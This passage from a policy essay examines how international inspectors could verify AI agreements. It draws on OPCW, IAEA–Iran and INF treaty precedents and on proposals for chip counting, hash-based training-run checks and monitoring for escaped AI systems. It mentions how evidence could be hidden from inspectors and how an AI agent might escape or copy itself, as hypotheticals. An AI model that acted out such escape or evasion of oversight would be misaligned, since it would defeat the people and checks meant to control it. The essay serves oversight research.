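A host can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting it into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, and chemicals leave traces that are hard to remove in four and a half days. This timing would work badly for AI, because somebody could copy a model onto a portable drive and wipe the machines much faster. AI inspectors would therefore need equipment that records continuously, so that they could check what happened before they arrived.

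No country had used a challenge inspection by 2021, and none is publicly known to have used one since. In the treaty's first five years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, but never asked for an inspection. Countries probably hold back for several reasons. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent, even if the suspect has only moved the evidence. The suspect can also demand an inspection in return.

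Countries had gentler options as well. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully handled members' shortcomings with measures ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance. When somebody used chemical weapons in Syria, governments set up special investigations instead. So the unused power may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. An AI agreement would do better to rely on routine and random visits, which don't require an accusation.

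Inspectorates are also targets for outside spies, and rules about staff loyalty do not help against them. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

### Iran's quarrel with the nuclear agency

The IAEA also employs its own inspectors, but it has still faced the accusation that damaged UNSCOM. Its dispute with Iran escalated in mid-2025, when each side accused the other of mishandling secrets. On 31 May the agency told its members that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Iran called this slanderous, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. American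 aircraft later joined the bombing.

Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation. Iran International reported that parliament accused the agency of giving the United States and Israel intelligence that had helped them. From 2 July, inspectors could visit only if Iran's Supreme National Security Council agreed, according to Semafor's *Iran suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025). An adviser to the speaker of parliament claimed that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Another politician said searchers had found "suspicious espionage chips" in inspectors' shoes.

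Grossi called the accusation that the IAEA had helped Israel "lies". According to The Jerusalem Post, he pointed out that the location of the bombed sites, and much of what went on in them, was public knowledge. The secrets known to have been shared went from Israel to the IAEA. Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and Israel gave the IAEA a significant part of what the agency knows about the programme. No independent evidence has confirmed Iran's accusation, but Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation repeated it in November 2026.

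Even honest inspectors can give a country's enemies information about it. The IAEA sends detailed, confidential reports on Iran to its 35-nation board, which includes the United States, and journalists often see them within hours. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday, is based on one of these reports. The report describes a letter in which Iran asked the agency to prevent anyone from disclosing or exploiting information about its programme, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for such information.

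The breakdown has left the agency unable to do much of its job. Early in 2026 it reported that Iran had let inspectors into nearly all of the undamaged sites at least once since the bombing, according to Newsday. But by November they had still not seen the bombed sites. The IAEA could not verify what had become of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which it should normally check every month. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

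Iran says talks on inspections can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi gave little weight to concern for the inspectors' safety, since his staff have kept visiting nuclear plants in Ukraine throughout the war. Iran has plenty of reasons to keep inspectors out even if it trusts them. But UNSCOM made the charge that inspectors spy believable, and a government that wants to end inspections can use it without proof.

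### What inspectors could check in a data centre

If the United States and China agreed to declare every very large training run and to test the resulting model before anyone used it, inspectors would first have to find the chips. This resembles counting Iraq's growth medium, because a country that had bought far more chips than its known data centres contain would have to account for the difference. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start with their sales records. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s use roughly 140 megawatts with cooling, as much as a small city. Smuggling makes the count less reliable, and American prosecutors have already brought several cases over chips sent illegally to China.

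The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Another uses separate devices to intercept the data that chips exchange, and a third uses devices that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Both sides would vet the interception devices beforehand, and the devices would check whether the chips were doing what their owner had declared. These devices could be added to existing chips, whereas the built-in features might require replacing chips that are not secure enough.

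Inspectors can often tell training from ordinary use without seeing the model. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, far more than chips need to exchange when answering users' questions. A rule could therefore cap the speed of the connections between chips, which would allow a data centre to run models but not to train big ones. The difference is shrinking, however, because in some newer methods the model spends much of its training producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use, and then learns from the best ones.

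Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a method inspectors could use to check a declared training run.

1. While it works, each chip occasionally saves a hash of the model's current weights in memory that its owner can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their hashes.
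4. The developer has to show which declared run each hash came from.
5. On a computer that both sides trust, a program repeats short stretches of the run and checks that each intermediate version really leads to the next.

The inspectors find out whether the record is genuine and whether the run stayed within the rules, and the weights never leave the trusted computer.

Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few chips. If a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, a randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being among those 10,000. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips all miss the secret run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors who checked 300 would catch the run about 95% of the time. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same odds. But the method depends on chips that store hashes accurately, which would require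 new hardware or changes to existing chips. It also can't catch a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about, so they have to count the country's chips first.

Test results are the easiest to check, since evaluation enclaves can already produce signed scores.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), low-tech methods are likely to be critical until better hardware exists. Inspectors could start within months with visits, seals and interviews. The study recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors would come across fewer secrets. For monitoring every use of a particular model, the most promising method it identifies is keeping the weights in a few closely watched places, with security that even the developer's own staff could not bypass.

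### Who would do the inspecting

Technical studies tend to focus more on sensors than on the people who read the sensor data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by researchers at the Oxford Martin School, starts from the premise that countries may not sign an agreement unless they can check whether the others are complying. After UNSCOM, a country would also want to know whom the inspectors work for, who sees their data, and who decides whether it has broken the rules.

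The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has written the most complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act applies. Owners would have to put any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

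The treaty would have its own technical body, which would approve the verification methods and see the results. If it judged that the checks at a site could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, even without proof of a breach, and inspectors or approved equipment would make sure they stayed off. This makes sense for a treaty that aims to prevent extinction, because waiting for proof could be fatal. But it also means that whoever controlled the technical body could shut down a rival's data centres by declaring the evidence inadequate. UNSCOM's staff were reporting to their home governments even when less was at stake.

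To protect secrets, the draft would allow for foreign inspectors to get less physical access to more sensitive facilities and rely more on automatic monitoring. This is managed access applied to AI. Military computing centres would be the obvious candidates, so the fewest people would be involved in checking the places where a government was most likely to use a hacking model.

The six-layer study focuses less on institutions. States would check one another using devices they had vetted together, which could analyse the data confidentially. The states would presumably still decide whether a breach had occurred. The study also calls for safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power, which is unusual in technical work.

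Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts for *Signals in the Noise* and propose an international network that could start work without permission from any government or developer. It would look for AI systems escaping human control, mainly in public sources such as conversations that users post online, internet address records and government purchasing records. Its money would come from outside the AI industry, at first from philanthropists. The network could only issue warnings, and others would have to act on them.

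The trade-off is that outsiders see much less. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting an AI system that copies itself to new computers as low without a regulator's help and high with it. They concede that analysts can't use public sources to detect a loss of control quickly or with much confidence, and that they haven't tested their methods on a confirmed case because there hasn't been one. Of the possible leads, their experts had the most confidence in network traffic to the companies that run frontier models. Monitoring that traffic is close to what an electronic spy agency does, so even this network of outsiders would need rules about what data it could keep.

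Inspectors can also work openly for rival governments, as they did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans could X-ray part of a missile inside its container, enough to distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one. Each side assumed that the visitors were reporting everything they saw, so it controlled what they could see. Each side also judged for itself whether the other was cheating. For the United States and China, this arrangement may be a more realistic starting point than a neutral body that both would suspect.

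### Where the talks stand

By early December 2026 no government had agreed to international inspections of its AI data centres, and talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had not come close to discussing them. The two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. In September, negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust over fierce competition and accusations of AI theft.

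Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met for two days in Washington. They reached no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, although American officials had announced plans for an incident channel before the meeting. The White House said the two countries would set up the channel and hold their next high-level exchange on AI by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

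On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the meeting included this.

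An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and began attacking American hospitals, a quick call from Beijing might persuade Washington that the attack wasn't deliberate. But each side decides what to tell the other, and neither can use the channel to check what it hears. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials support the talks because they offer insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Although that is a sensible reason to talk, it also gives Beijing good reason to share little.

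### Inspection on the two tests

Judged by the release test, inspection is most useful against a large secret training run. A government or company would have to conceal thousands of chips and heavy electricity use, and random checks would probably catch a run on known machines. If inspectors could also confirm safety test results, each side would have less reason to rush out an unsafe model for fear that the other would do so first.

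They would struggle with models that already exist. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of a leading open model, and MIRI's draft would allow anyone to keep that many outside the monitored facilities. A criminal or a spy agency could run a stolen hacking model on them without exceeding the chip limit.

Inspection also depends on the consent of the inspected country. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites for more than a year despite a binding agreement. Butler wanted the Security Council's permanent members to stop using their vetoes to protect friendly countries that broke arms control rules. In an AI agreement, the countries most likely to be suspected of violations would include the United States and China, which as permanent members could veto any punishment. The only real penalty would be that the other side stopped complying too. The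 same threat was the main thing that held the missile treaty together for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019.

American consent looks unlikely at present, since Washington reportedly wants to test new models even before Britain, one of its closest allies.

The result on the capture test depends on who is trying to abuse the technology.

A leader who wants sole use of a powerful model can dismiss almost any domestic overseer, but not foreign inspectors. If a president secretly ordered a company to train a far stronger model for the government alone, Chinese inspectors would have strong reason to notice and object. Rivals that know about a project can also prepare for it, which reduces the gap in capabilities that Davidson and colleagues fear. The leader could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would itself be a clear warning.

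The protection is weaker against abuse by a government that takes part in the inspections. UNSCOM was subject to the second route to capture when the United States kept intercepts it had collected for the inspectors, and to a variant of the first when American technicians used UNSCOM's equipment as cover for spying. UNMOVIC's employment rules would help with inspectors' loyalty, but they would not settle who built the network taps, and a tap with a hidden transmitter would be a much better spying device than an antenna in a camera relay. Each side should therefore be able to buy several copies of a device, take apart some chosen at random and install the others. Inspectors should also leave with only a short, agreed report.

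An AI inspectorate would struggle to match developers' salaries, so it would be tempted to borrow experts, as UNSCOM did. It would do better to hire them at market salaries and bar them from returning to a developer for a few years after they leave.

Finally, inspection does almost nothing to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens. Arms treaties deal with dangers to other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas in war but lets police use it against a crowd. An AI agreement would probably make a similar exception for domestic use, because the governments writing it would not want limits on what they do at home. Under such an agreement, inspectors would have no breach to report if an agency used a properly declared and tested model to break into opposition politicians' phones.

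A treaty could help a little by letting foreign inspectors check, without reading the log itself, that each government kept a complete log of its agencies' use of such models. The country's own courts or legislature would still have to read the log and be free to act on it.
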